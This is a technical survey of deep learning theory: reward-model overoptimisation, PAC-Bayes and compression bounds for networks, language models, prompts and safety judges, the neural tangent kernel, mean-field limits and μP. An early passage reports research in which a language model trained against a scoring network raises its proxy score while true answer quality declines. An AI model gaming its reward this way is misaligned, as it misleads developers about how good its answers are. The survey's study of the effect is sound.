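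The experiments used over 400,000 processor-hours. A curve fitted to the early part of a run predicted the outcome at 100,000 processor-hours well. Some design choices changed the ceiling on performance, while others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it, so the method that leads after a short run may not lead after a long one. The curve describes average success on new problems of the same kind as those in training.

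Predicting success is harder when no program can check the answers and a second network has to score them. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured what happens as a language model learns to please such a network. With *d* as a measure of how far training has moved the model from its starting behaviour, the change in the true quality of its answers followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

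where α and β are new constants that depend on the size of the scoring network. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality peaks at *d* = 4.5 and is back where it started at *d* = 12, while the score that training maximises keeps rising. The researchers could locate the peak because they used a larger network to define true quality. Developers who train a model on human preferences have no such reference, so they need fresh human judgements to tell when they have passed it.

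## PAC-Bayes bounds for real networks, 2017 to 2026

A scaling law predicts a model's loss but does not bound it. Some researchers kept looking for bounds, and from 2017 they obtained error bounds below 100% for networks with many more weights than training examples. Almost all of these bounds rest on the PAC-Bayes theorem, which David McAllester published in the late 1990s. The theorem's penalty differs between functions and can be small for the function that training produces.

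### McAllester's theorem

Before seeing any data, the user picks a prior *P*, which is a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights. After training, the user picks a posterior *Q*, usually a small cloud of settings around the trained weights. The theorem concerns a randomised network, which draws fresh weights from *Q* for every prediction. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a form that reads as follows for a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, every *Q* satisfies

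$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[L(h)]\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat L(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *h* is a single network, $L(h)$ is its expected loss on new examples, and $\hat L(h)$ is its average loss on the *n* i.i.d. training examples. $\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}$ is the average over random draws from *Q*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right]$$

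measures how far *Q* is from *P*, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If *Q* is simply *P* confined to one region of weights, the divergence is ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability that a random draw from *P* lands in that region. For 5,000 nats, *p* is about $10^{-2171}$.

That sounds hopeless, but the penalty is moderate. With a divergence of 5,000 nats, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5{,}000+9.1}{100{,}000}}\approx0.22$$

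A randomised network that misclassifies 3% of its training images will therefore misclassify at most about 25% of new ones, with 95% confidence.

The number of weights does not appear in the formula. Suppose *P* and *Q* are bell curves with the same spread σ for every weight, *P* centred on $w_0$ and *Q* on the trained weights *w*. The divergence is then $|w-w_0|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If training error stays low when random noise of size 0.1 is added to the trained weights, σ can be 0.1, and training that moves the weights a distance of 10 gives a divergence of 5,000 nats. If the error stays low with noise of 0.2, σ can be 0.2 for both curves, which reduces the divergence to 1,250 nats and the penalty to 0.11. So the bound is lower for a network whose training error stays low over a wide region around its weights, which researchers call a flat minimum.

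### Why the theorem holds

Write Δ(*h*) for the gap between $L(h)$ and $\hat L(h)$. For one network that the user fixed in advance, large gaps are rare, and a refinement of Hoeffding's argument shows that $e^{2n\Delta(h)^2}$, averaged over all possible training sets, is at most $2\sqrt n$. Since *P* does not depend on the data, the same limit holds for the average over networks drawn from *P*. By Markov's inequality, all but a fraction δ of training sets then satisfy

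$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\left[e^{2n\Delta(h)^2}\right]\le\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}$$

To get from *P* to *Q*, the proof uses an inequality that holds for any two distributions and any function φ:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_P[e^{\varphi}]$$

Setting φ to $2n\Delta(h)^2$ gives $2n\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\Delta^2]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)$. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so dividing by 2*n* and taking the root gives the theorem. *Q* can depend on the training data in any way, because the inequality that introduces *Q* holds for every *Q*.

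The square root makes the bound looser than necessary when the training error is close to zero. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) used a sharper form of the theorem that avoids the square root. If the network in the worked case made no training errors, the sharper form would limit its test error to about 9.5% instead of 22%.

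### Short files and small penalties

A single network with real-valued weights has probability zero under a bell curve, so its divergence is infinite and *Q* has to be a cloud. But a computer stores each weight with finitely many bits, so a prior can give every network it can store a positive probability. If *Q* is then one network *h*, the divergence is ln(1/*P*(*h*)). A convenient choice is $P(h)=2^{-b}$, where *b* is the length in bits of a compressed file from which a fixed program can rebuild the network. The file must also show where it ends, or the probabilities could add up to more than 1. The divergence is then *b* ln 2, so 5,000 nats correspond to a file of about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes.

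This special case has a simpler proof, which uses the union bound for finite classes but divides the permitted failure probability δ unequally. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to each network *h* with failure probability δ*P*(*h*).

With 50,000 images, a penalty of 10 percentage points limits the file to about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes, while a network with 10 million 32-bit weights takes up 40 megabytes. Anything the user fixes before seeing the data doesn't count toward this limit, including the architecture, the random starting weights and even a whole network that someone else trained on other data. Much of the later progress depends on this rule.

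### From MNIST to ImageNet

In 2001 John Langford and Rich Caruana calculated PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with two hidden units. For each weight, they measured how much noise they could add before the training error rose by about one percentage point. This method doesn't work for large networks, where almost any single weight can change without visible effect. Dziugaite and Roy instead started from a trained network and used stochastic gradient descent to minimise the bound itself, adjusting the centre and the spread of *Q* for every weight. They centred *P* on the random starting weights.

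On a two-class version of MNIST, Dziugaite and Roy obtained error bounds of 16% to 22% for several architectures, some with millions of weights. This was a large advance, since VC bounds on the same data are already vacuous for a network with 72 units in its first layer, but the new bounds were still five to seven times the roughly 3% obtained from held-out data. They also apply only to a randomised network that redraws its weights for each image, which nobody would deploy. The theorem does not cover the fixed network at the centre of the distribution from which those weights are drawn.

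Bounds based on compression apply to a single network rather than a randomized one. In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues compressed MobileNet, an ImageNet network, to about 350 kilobytes and proved that the compressed version misclassifies at most 96.5% of new images. Random guessing misclassifies 99.9%, and the uncompressed network about 30%. The bound is barely informative, but it was the first for a realistic network on a problem of that size. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues produced tighter bounds in 2022 by training only within a low-dimensional subspace of the weights and rounding the result coarsely. To keep the bound within 10 percentage points of the training error on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, the compressed file could be no larger than about 4.3 kilobytes.

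### Language models by document and by token

A language model's loss, −ln *p*, has no upper limit because the model may give the actual next token a probability near zero. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues bounded the loss by mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution, weighted by a small α. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, the loss cannot exceed about 13.1.

Dependence between tokens is harder to handle. Lotfi's team first treated whole documents as the independent examples. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that this approach gave nonvacuous bounds only when the models were compressed more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded their performance. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

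Later that year, Lotfi and colleagues treated tokens, rather than documents, as the examples. They compared the loss on each training token with the average loss over all the tokens that might have followed the same text. These differences are not independent, but each averages zero given everything before it, so Azuma's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's, still applies. For a collection of 10 million documents of 1,000 tokens each, keeping the penalty to a tenth of the loss's range limits the model's file to 36 kilobytes if documents are the examples, but 36 megabytes if tokens are. They obtained bounds this way for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

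But the token bound is a weaker guarantee. It limits the loss on other possible continuations of the texts in the training set, not on new texts. If a training document contains the words "The patient was given", the bound covers what else might have followed those words in that document, but not a question about a patient whom no document mentions.

### Bounds that tighten with scale

Finzi and colleagues bounded the same quantity more tightly. Let *N* be the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *b* the bits per parameter after rounding. The complexity per token is then close to

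$$C=\frac{N}{D}\,b\ln2$$

Azuma's inequality gives a penalty proportional to $\sqrt C$. Finzi and colleagues proved a new inequality whose largest term is proportional to *C* itself, and whose square-root term is small if the model's loss stays close to the loss expected under its own probabilities. For a typical model with three bits per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, *C* is about 1/9.

| Part of the bound | Formula | Size in nats per token |
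|---|---|---|
| Complexity times the loss of random guessing | $C\ln V$ | 1.2 |
| Smoothing the predictions | $\sqrt{2C}$ | 0.5 |
| Damage from rounding the weights | measured | 0.1 |
| Variation of the loss | $\Sigma\sqrt C$ | 0.03 |

*V* is the size of the vocabulary, here 50,000, and Σ measures the variation. The total is about 1.8 nats, and the training loss is about 2, so the test loss is at most 3.8. The training loss corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct next token, the bound to 2% and random guessing to 0.002%. The bound is far from vacuous but very loose, since the gap between training and test loss is extremely small for language models that see each text about once.

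On the compute-optimal path, the ratio of parameters to training tokens, *N*/*D*, stays at about 1/20. Finzi and colleagues examined the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and have public training data. As the models grew, the loss varied less and rounding did less damage, so the bound tightened. This reverses the classical expectation that a larger model needs a larger allowance for overfitting.

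But the two shrinking parts make up only 0.13 of the 1.8 nats in the example. The other two stay the same unless larger models need fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues argue that they do, because the information a model takes in from its training text grows more slowly than its number of parameters. At two bits per parameter, with all else equal, the total would drop to about 1.25 nats. Training on more text helps more. For the version of Llama 3 trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, all the parts except the damage from rounding would add up to less than 0.1 nats, though rounding might damage such a model more.

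The bound covers a copy of the model with rounded weights and smoothed predictions. It also applies only to the training contexts, so it does not cover a conversation with a user.

### Prompts

Developers often adapt a finished language model by changing very little of it. PAC-Bayes bounds don't penalize anything fixed before the adaptation data is seen, so nearly the whole system is exempt. In the extreme case, only the prompt changes. The hypothesis class is then the set of all possible prompts, and the prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt's text. In 2023, Victor Akinwande and colleagues applied this idea to image classification. With thousands of labelled examples, they obtained bounds within a few percentage points of the test error.

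*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) reports PAC-Bayes bounds for prompts using 150 to 300 examples. The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to detect hate speech and had a program search for the prompt with the best bound. To improve the prior, they first told the language model that the next text would be a prompt for classifying hate speech. With this introduction, "Is this hate speech?" had a divergence of 17 nats, an error bound of 46.8% at 90% confidence, and a measured error of 11.2%. A long prompt that the program had chosen for accuracy alone had a measured error of 14.1%, but its divergence was 83 nats and its bound was a vacuous 163%.

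The bound applies to the prompt and model exactly as a developer would use them, but 46.8% is hardly better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. The bound also requires that the language model did not see the labelled examples during training, which an outsider cannot easily check for a public data set like this one.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, certified Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, after reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Because the model's answers are partly random and the number of possible answers is enormous, they separated the randomness from the model. Adding a suitable random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total is equivalent to sampling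 from the model's probabilities. Once those random numbers are fixed, the answer depends only on the problem and the weights, so the compression bound applies.

Their theorem does not depend on how training produced the final weights. They first trained a "teacher" with a large update, then trained a "student" to imitate it with an update of only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each of those numbers to one of five values. The last column of the table shows the result of applying their theorem to the sizes they report.

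| Task | Training problems | Size of the update | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

In each case, about 2.2 points of the penalty come from checking the student on 4,096 randomly chosen training problems instead of all of them. On database queries, Zhu and colleagues also bounded the reward used in training. The student scored 0.64, the guaranteed score was 0.56 and the original model scored 0.04. This is good evidence that the student learned something general rather than just memorising the training problems.

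The guarantee applies to new problems from the same source as the training problems. It covers the student, not the teacher, and the student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy. Training the small update directly with reinforcement learning, without a teacher, made the bound 15% worse on average.

### Judges of other models

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certified judges, which are language models that classify another model's answers as safe or unsafe. They adapted five existing judges to new sets of labelled answers. Their most compact update to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard changes one number in each of 32 layers. At two bits per number, these changes take 64 bits. Storing a separate scale for every layer would add 512 bits, but a single shared scale adds only 16, for a total of 80.

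The results for the largest Qwen3Guard model show how the bound depends on the amount of data. The last column gives the measured error after an ordinary update, whose description is too long to give a useful bound.

| Data set | Labelled answers | Bound | Measured error, compact update | Measured error, ordinary update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26.5% | 14.3% | 10.7% |
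| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8% | 15.1% | 11.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9% | 16.2% | 14.1% |

On BeaverTails, the bound is within one percentage point of the measured error, and it covers the same judge that a company would deploy. But the compact update made the judge worse on all four data sets and raised its error on Egida by more than half.

The certificate assumes that the judged model, its settings, its instructions and the mix of user requests stay the same. The mix may include attacks, and Egida contains only attacks. But if attackers change their methods after seeing what the judge misses, the mix changes, and Lamb and colleagues would have to calculate a new bound from new labelled answers.

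### Certificates through a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues found a way to certify a network without compressing or randomising it. They train a second, simpler network that has a good bound of its own. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two networks disagree. It follows that

$$\text{error of the original}\le\text{error of the surrogate}+\text{rate of disagreement}$$

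A PAC-Bayes or compression bound limits the first term on the right. Unlabelled data are enough to limit the second, because checking whether two networks agree requires no labels. Negrea and colleagues had used a similar approach to answer Nagarajan and Kolter's objection to uniform convergence, but here a computer can calculate every term.

With a compressed surrogate, the bound on an MNIST network's error was 3.45% at 99% confidence, compared with a measured error of 0.50%. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the bound was 35.1% and the measured error 5.8%. Bounds based on the size of the weights exceeded $10^8$ percent for both networks. Much of the slack on CIFAR-10 came from a poor surrogate, which had a test error of 15%. The bound adds the surrogate's error to the original network's, so it would exceed the original's error even if both made the same mistakes.

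The method also helps when a certificate covers only a copy of the deployed model, because a company with enough unlabelled data can bound how often the two disagree. For two small language models that classify product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues bounded the difference in error between the original and a version rounded to four bits at about 2%. Neither version was compact enough for a useful bound on its own error, so the result showed only that the two perform alike.

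### Certifying without explaining

Wilson, who worked on the language-model bounds, cites results like these to defend classical theory, but they do not explain why training finds networks with small bounds. Dziugaite and Roy started from the hypothesis that gradient descent finds good solutions only when a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. Their bounds show that such regions exist around the networks they trained, but not whether gradient descent has to end up in one.

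Lamb and colleagues argue that their bounds are more informative than a held-out test. A test gives two updates with the same held-out error the same guarantee, even if one is a thousand times longer than the other, while a PAC-Bayes bound gives the shorter one a better guarantee. They found that the bounds closely followed the length of the update, but some such pattern was inevitable because length is part of the formula. However, the long, ordinary updates did better on new data than the compact ones. A short description is therefore enough to guarantee a small gap between training and test error, but a model can generalise well without a short description. When the researchers chose among compact updates to one judge, picking the update with the best bound led to an average test error of 21.7%, compared with 20.9% when they picked the one with the lowest held-out error.

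The explanation is also limited because the bound does not penalize the complexity of the base model. An 80-bit update to a model with eight billion parameters contains almost none of the model's information, and the bound does not address how the rest of the model became useful. The surrogate for CIFAR-10 is an extreme case. Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on half of the training images, which added no penalty to the bound, and then applied an update of about 30 bytes that hardly improved it. The resulting guarantee is close to an ordinary test of the first network on the other half of the images.

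### When a held-out test is tighter

When labelled examples are plentiful, a held-out test nearly always gives a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes. Dziugaite and Roy's results are typical, with 3% from a held-out test and 16% from PAC-Bayes. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement between the original networks and their surrogates. Testing the original networks directly on these labelled images would have given bounds of about 0.7% and 6.5%. The best surrogate results were 1.8% and 17.4%, from networks trained on a random subset of the data and tested on the rest. The method is useful when unlabelled data are plentiful but labels are scarce.

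PAC-Bayes bounds are most competitive when labels are so scarce that researchers don't want to hold any out for testing. Lamb and colleagues compared them with bounds from an ordinary held-out test, varying the share of examples held out. When that share was very small, the PAC-Bayes bound was lower by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became tighter once they held out about 10% of the examples on those data sets, or 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two bounds were always within 3 points of each other.

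Even for Egida, holding out 10% leaves only 79 answers for testing. Hoeffding's inequality gives a test that size a one-sided margin of 13.8 points. If the ordinary update, trained on the other 90%, still had an error of 9.7% on those 79 answers, the test would bound its error at about 23.5%. The PAC-Bayes bound for the less accurate compact judge was 36%.

A held-out test also adapts more easily to a new source of data. Zhu and colleagues proved a version of their bound for problems from a different domain, but it requires labelled problems from that domain. Because training did not use those problems, the bound has no penalty for the size of the update and reduces to Hoeffding's inequality applied to a fresh test set.

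## Infinitely wide networks and learning mechanics, 2018 to 2026

A PAC-Bayes bound can certify a trained network without explaining how training found it. In 2018 theorists began to analyze training itself, in networks so wide that the equations become solvable. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that an infinitely wide network trained by gradient descent behaves like a kernel method, a relative of the support vector machine. This result led to proofs that gradient descent reaches zero training loss even though the problem is nonconvex, but the networks analyzed this way differ from real ones in an important way.

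### The neural tangent kernel

A network's output on input $x$ is $f(x)$, and $\nabla f(x)$ lists the slope of that output with respect to each weight. If the weights change by a small amount $\Delta$, the output changes by about $\nabla f(x)\cdot\Delta$. Treating this approximation as exact linearises the network, which means its output becomes a linear function of the weights, though it can still be a nonlinear function of the input.

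Let $e_j=f(x_j)-y_j$ be the error on training example *j*. With very small steps, gradient descent on the squared loss $\tfrac12\sum_j e_j^2$ moves the weights θ at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_j e_j\,\nabla f(x_j)$$

The dot product of this with $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the rate at which the output for example *i* changes. The target doesn't move, so the error changes at the same rate:

$$\frac{de_i}{dt}=-\sum_j K(x_i,x_j)\,e_j,\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(x)\cdot\nabla f(x')$$

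*K* is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. It measures how strongly a training step on one example affects the output for another.

This equation holds for any network, but *K* normally changes along with the weights. If *K* stays constant, the equation is easy to solve. Take two training examples with the kernel values

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2.05&1.95\\1.95&2.05\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 4 and 0.1. The part of the error that both examples share shrinks as $e^{-4t}$, and the difference between their errors shrinks as $e^{-0.1t}$. After one unit of time, 2% of the shared part and 90% of the difference remain.

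These could be two nearly identical messages. If both are spam and the network starts with an output of zero, the error is the same for both and soon disappears. If one is mislabelled as harmless, the error lies entirely in the difference between them, and reducing it to 2% takes 40 units of time. Jacot and colleagues point out that this is a reason to stop training early, before the network fits the slow directions, which are more likely to contain noise.

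The squared loss is convex in the outputs but not in the weights. If the kernel is constant and all its eigenvalues are positive, the outputs converge to their targets and cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

A constant kernel also settles what the network will predict on new inputs. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, give the formula for a network that starts with zero output:

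$$f(x)=k(x)\cdot K^{-1}y$$

Here $k(x)$ lists the similarities between the new input and the training examples, and $y$ lists the labels. If both training messages are spam, labeled +1, a third message with a similarity of 1.8 to each gets a score of (1.8 + 1.8)/4 = 0.9.

### Why width holds the kernel still

Consider a network with one hidden layer of *m* units,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\max(0,\,w_r\cdot x)$$

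where each $a_r$ is +1 or −1 at random and training adjusts only the $w_r$. To change the output by 1, each unit has to contribute only 1/*m* of the change. Because of the factor $1/\sqrt m$, this means that the unit itself changes by about $1/\sqrt m$. With a million units, that is 0.001.

For this network, $K(x,x')$ is the dot product $x\cdot x'$ times the share of hidden units that are active on both inputs. Changes of 0.001 switch very few units on or off, so the share hardly changes. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) proved that the kernel's change during training shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$. Jacot and colleagues had shown that the kernel of a deep network stays constant when its layers become infinitely wide one after another. Arora and colleagues proved that if a finite network is wide enough, its predictions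 end up close to the kernel's.

### Proofs that gradient descent succeeds

Du and colleagues used this to prove that training converges. While the weights stay near their starting values, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix stays above half of its infinite-width value, $\lambda_0$, so the error shrinks exponentially. The weights therefore move only a short distance in total, and in a wide enough network they never leave the region where the eigenvalue bound holds. With probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, the squared training error at time *t* is at most $e^{-\lambda_0t}$ times its initial value.

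The theorem requires that no two inputs point in the same direction and that the number of hidden units be of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$, where *n* is the number of examples. It doesn't require the labels to be related to the inputs, so it also covers the random labels of the 2016 experiment and cannot by itself show that the trained network will do well on new data.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved convergence for deep networks, including convolutional and residual ones, if their width is a large enough polynomial in the number of examples, $n$, and the number of layers. They acknowledged that the polynomials were too large for practical networks. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the power of $n$ in the required width from 24 to 8. *On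 the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) showed that one layer with on the order of $n^3$ units is enough, and the others can be much narrower. Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, brought the required network size close to the theoretical minimum, which is about as many weights as examples.

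The last column of the table gives values for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, leaving out constants, logarithms, and the factors for depth and the distance between examples.

| Result | Network | Units needed | With 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer | $n^6$ | $2\times10^{28}$ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep | $n^{24}$ per layer | $6\times10^{112}$ |
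| Zou and Gu | Deep | $n^8$ per layer | $4\times10^{37}$ |
| *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* | Deep | $n^3$ in one layer | $10^{14}$ |
| Bombari and colleagues | Deep, smooth units | $\sqrt n$ per layer | 224 |

A width of 224 is realistic, but the logarithmic factor is large. Bombari and colleagues' condition multiplies the number of examples by the eighth power of its logarithm, which is almost 200 million for 50,000 images. Their theorem also requires smooth units, a specially chosen starting point for gradient descent, and data that satisfy a condition on how much smooth functions of the data can vary.

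So theorists had recovered a convergence guarantee for networks, but one that held most easily at widths nobody could build.

### What a fixed kernel misses

The kernel limit also rules out feature learning, which is a more serious problem than the width requirement. In a real image network, units that start out random come to respond to edges, textures and eventually objects. In the kernel limit, training barely changes how each hidden unit responds to an input. These tiny changes add up to a large change in the output, but no unit comes to detect anything new. Researchers call this behaviour lazy, a term from Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues.

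How much trained networks outperform fixed kernels depends on the task and the amount of data. Arora and colleagues worked out how to compute the exact kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network and tested it on CIFAR-10. It reached 77% accuracy, ten points more than the best earlier result for a fixed kernel. Trained networks of the same design, without batch normalisation or data augmentation, did only about five or six points better.

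The kernel can outperform a ResNet when there are very few training images. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), a 14-layer kernel trained on 320 images scored 36.6%, while a ResNet scored 33.2%. The kernel was still one percentage point ahead with 640 images, but the ResNet could overtake it with 1,280.

Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, expanded CIFAR-10 twentyfold with altered copies and raised the record accuracy for a pure kernel method to 91.2%. The method computes a similarity for every pair of images, and a million images form about half a trillion pairs, so the calculation had to run on many processors at once. The ResNet that Bazinet and colleagues certified got about 94% right without computing these similarities. These results make it hard to dismiss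 the kernel as a caricature, at least for small images, but they also show that a gap remains despite a great deal of computation.

The gap is provably very large on some tasks. Suppose a message is described by 1,000 words, each present or absent with equal probability, and it counts as spam exactly when two particular words are both present or both absent. The 499,500 possible pairs define rules that are uncorrelated with one another. Geometrically, these rules are perpendicular vectors of equal length.

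With *n* training messages, a kernel method can output only weighted sums of *n* functions, one for each message. Those sums fill a space of at most *n* dimensions, which can capture on average at most *n*/499,500 of each rule. With 50,000 messages, any kernel the engineer fixed in advance can therefore explain at most 10% of the variation in the labels, averaged over the possible pairs. Yet 40 messages contain enough information to identify the right pair almost with certainty, since any given wrong pair has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching all 40 labels.

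A computer could find the pair by checking every possible pair. Gradient descent does not search that way and needs more data, but it can still do better than a kernel. Simon and colleagues cite proofs that networks need fewer examples than kernels on similar tasks, where the inputs follow a bell curve and the answers depend on only a few directions in the data. The networks need fewer because their hidden units turn towards those directions. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also refer to a result for three-layer residual networks that provably no kernel method can match.

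The NTK remains useful where the weights move little. Simon and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning language models comes close to this condition, and researchers use the NTK to estimate which training examples influenced a given output.

### A limit in which features move

Whether an infinitely wide network is lazy depends on how the output is scaled. Mean-field theory, which several groups developed around 2018, replaces the factor $1/\sqrt m$ by $1/m$:

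$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\max(0,\,w_r\cdot x)$$

The output is now an average over the units, so it can change by 1 only if typical units also change by about 1. This requires a step size that grows with *m*. For a million hidden units, the approximate sizes are as follows.

| | Kernel limit | Mean-field limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Output before training | 1 | 0.001 |
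| Change in each unit during training | 0.001 | 1 |

With so many units, a theorist can track their distribution instead of each unit, much as physicists describe a gas by its density instead of its individual molecules. Each unit moves down the slope of the loss, and the units influence one another only through the shared error. The equation for the error still holds, but its kernel changes during training, so the simple exponential solution no longer applies.

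Convergence proofs become weaker when they assume an infinitely wide network. In 2018 Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved that if an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer starts from a suitable point and its training converges, it reaches the lowest possible loss. They did not show how fast training converges or how wide a finite network must be to do the same.

The same contrast appears in small networks. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. Changing the output multiplier can thus move a network towards or away from feature learning.

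Theorists have equations that track the kernel at every layer of a deep network throughout training. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) argues that these equations describe the learned features only implicitly, as quantities that must be consistent with one another. To get explicit formulas, it turns to simpler networks without nonlinear activation functions and calculates each layer's features after one step of gradient descent.

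### Carrying step sizes to larger models

The most practical result of this work is the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, by Greg Yang and Edward Hu, which addresses a problem in choosing the step size. The best step size for a small model is usually too large for a wide one, and it is expensive to search for a better value by training the wide model repeatedly.

The problem can be seen in a single hidden unit, which adds up *m* inputs of size about 1, each multiplied by a weight. At the start, the weights have random signs and a size of about $1/\sqrt m$, so most of the sum cancels and the result is about 1. The changes from training do not cancel, because they all push the sum in the direction that lowers the loss. If Adam changes every weight by 0.001, the sum changes by up to 0.26 in a layer of width 256 and by up to 8.2 in a layer of width 8,192. To keep the change the same in the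 wider layer, the engineer has to divide the step size by 32.

μP works out such a rule for every kind of layer. It writes the step size as

$$\eta=\eta_0\,m^{c}$$

where $\eta_0$ is the same for all widths and the exponent *c* depends on the layer and the optimiser. For hidden layers under Adam it is −1. Yang and Hu proved that if training neither blows up nor stalls as the width grows, the limit is of one of two types, lazy or feature-learning. μP is the choice that lets features change as much as possible in every layer.

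Simon and colleagues reproduce a test with transformers, the usual design for language models, on text from Wikipedia. Under the ordinary scaling, the best step size fell as the models got wider. Under μP it was nearly constant, so an engineer could have found it on the narrowest model. In 2022 Yang and colleagues tried this at a larger scale, tuning a model with 40 million parameters and using its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took 7% as much computation as the final training run. A year later, the chip company Cerebras used μP for some of the language models it released.

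The theory behind μP describes infinite width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at ordinary widths. Its practical use depends on how quickly the best settings stop changing as models grow, and Simon and colleagues describe only first steps towards predicting that. Two competing rules for depth lead to different solutions in transformers, and it isn't yet clear which limit is more important. μP also ensures only that a sensible step size for a small model remains sensible for a large one, and doesn't guarantee a low loss or good answers.

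### Learning mechanics

In April 2026 Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory, which they called learning mechanics. The theory would use a few aggregate quantities to describe how training proceeds, as mechanics describes a fluid without tracking every molecule. They base their case on solvable models, informative limits, simple empirical laws, progress in understanding training settings, and patterns that recur in very different networks.

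Deep linear networks, which have several layers but no bends, are their main example of a solvable model that isn't lazy. Take two layers with one weight each, which must learn a pattern of strength σ. The loss is $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-\sigma)^2$. If both weights start equal, their product *s* obeys

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=2s(\sigma-s)$$

Growth is slow while *s* is small, then fast, then slow again near σ. Starting from *s* = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned after 1.04 units of time. By then, a pattern of strength 1 has reached less than 1% of its final value, and it is half learned only after 3.45 units. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, for simple data and carefully chosen initial weights, training a deep linear network splits into separate equations like this one. The network learns the patterns one after another, strongest first, and ordinary networks often do something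 similar.

The wide-network limits are the second part of the case. Many theorists believe that a practical network roughly approximates an infinite one, just as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say that a benefit of finite size would refute it if no infinite network could obtain that benefit in another way. Nobody has yet proved the hypothesis or stated it precisely.

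Their empirical laws include scaling laws, the edge of stability, and regularities inside the network such as neural collapse. Late in training, an image classifier's last hidden layer responds almost identically to all images of a category, and the average responses for each category end up equally far apart. Theorists have since derived this arrangement for a common loss function with a little weight decay.

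μP is the best example of progress with training settings. Another is a rule for stochastic gradient descent: doubling both the batch size and the step size leaves the path of training nearly unchanged, if the number of examples processed is the same. For Adam, the theory calls for multiplying the step size by only $\sqrt2$.

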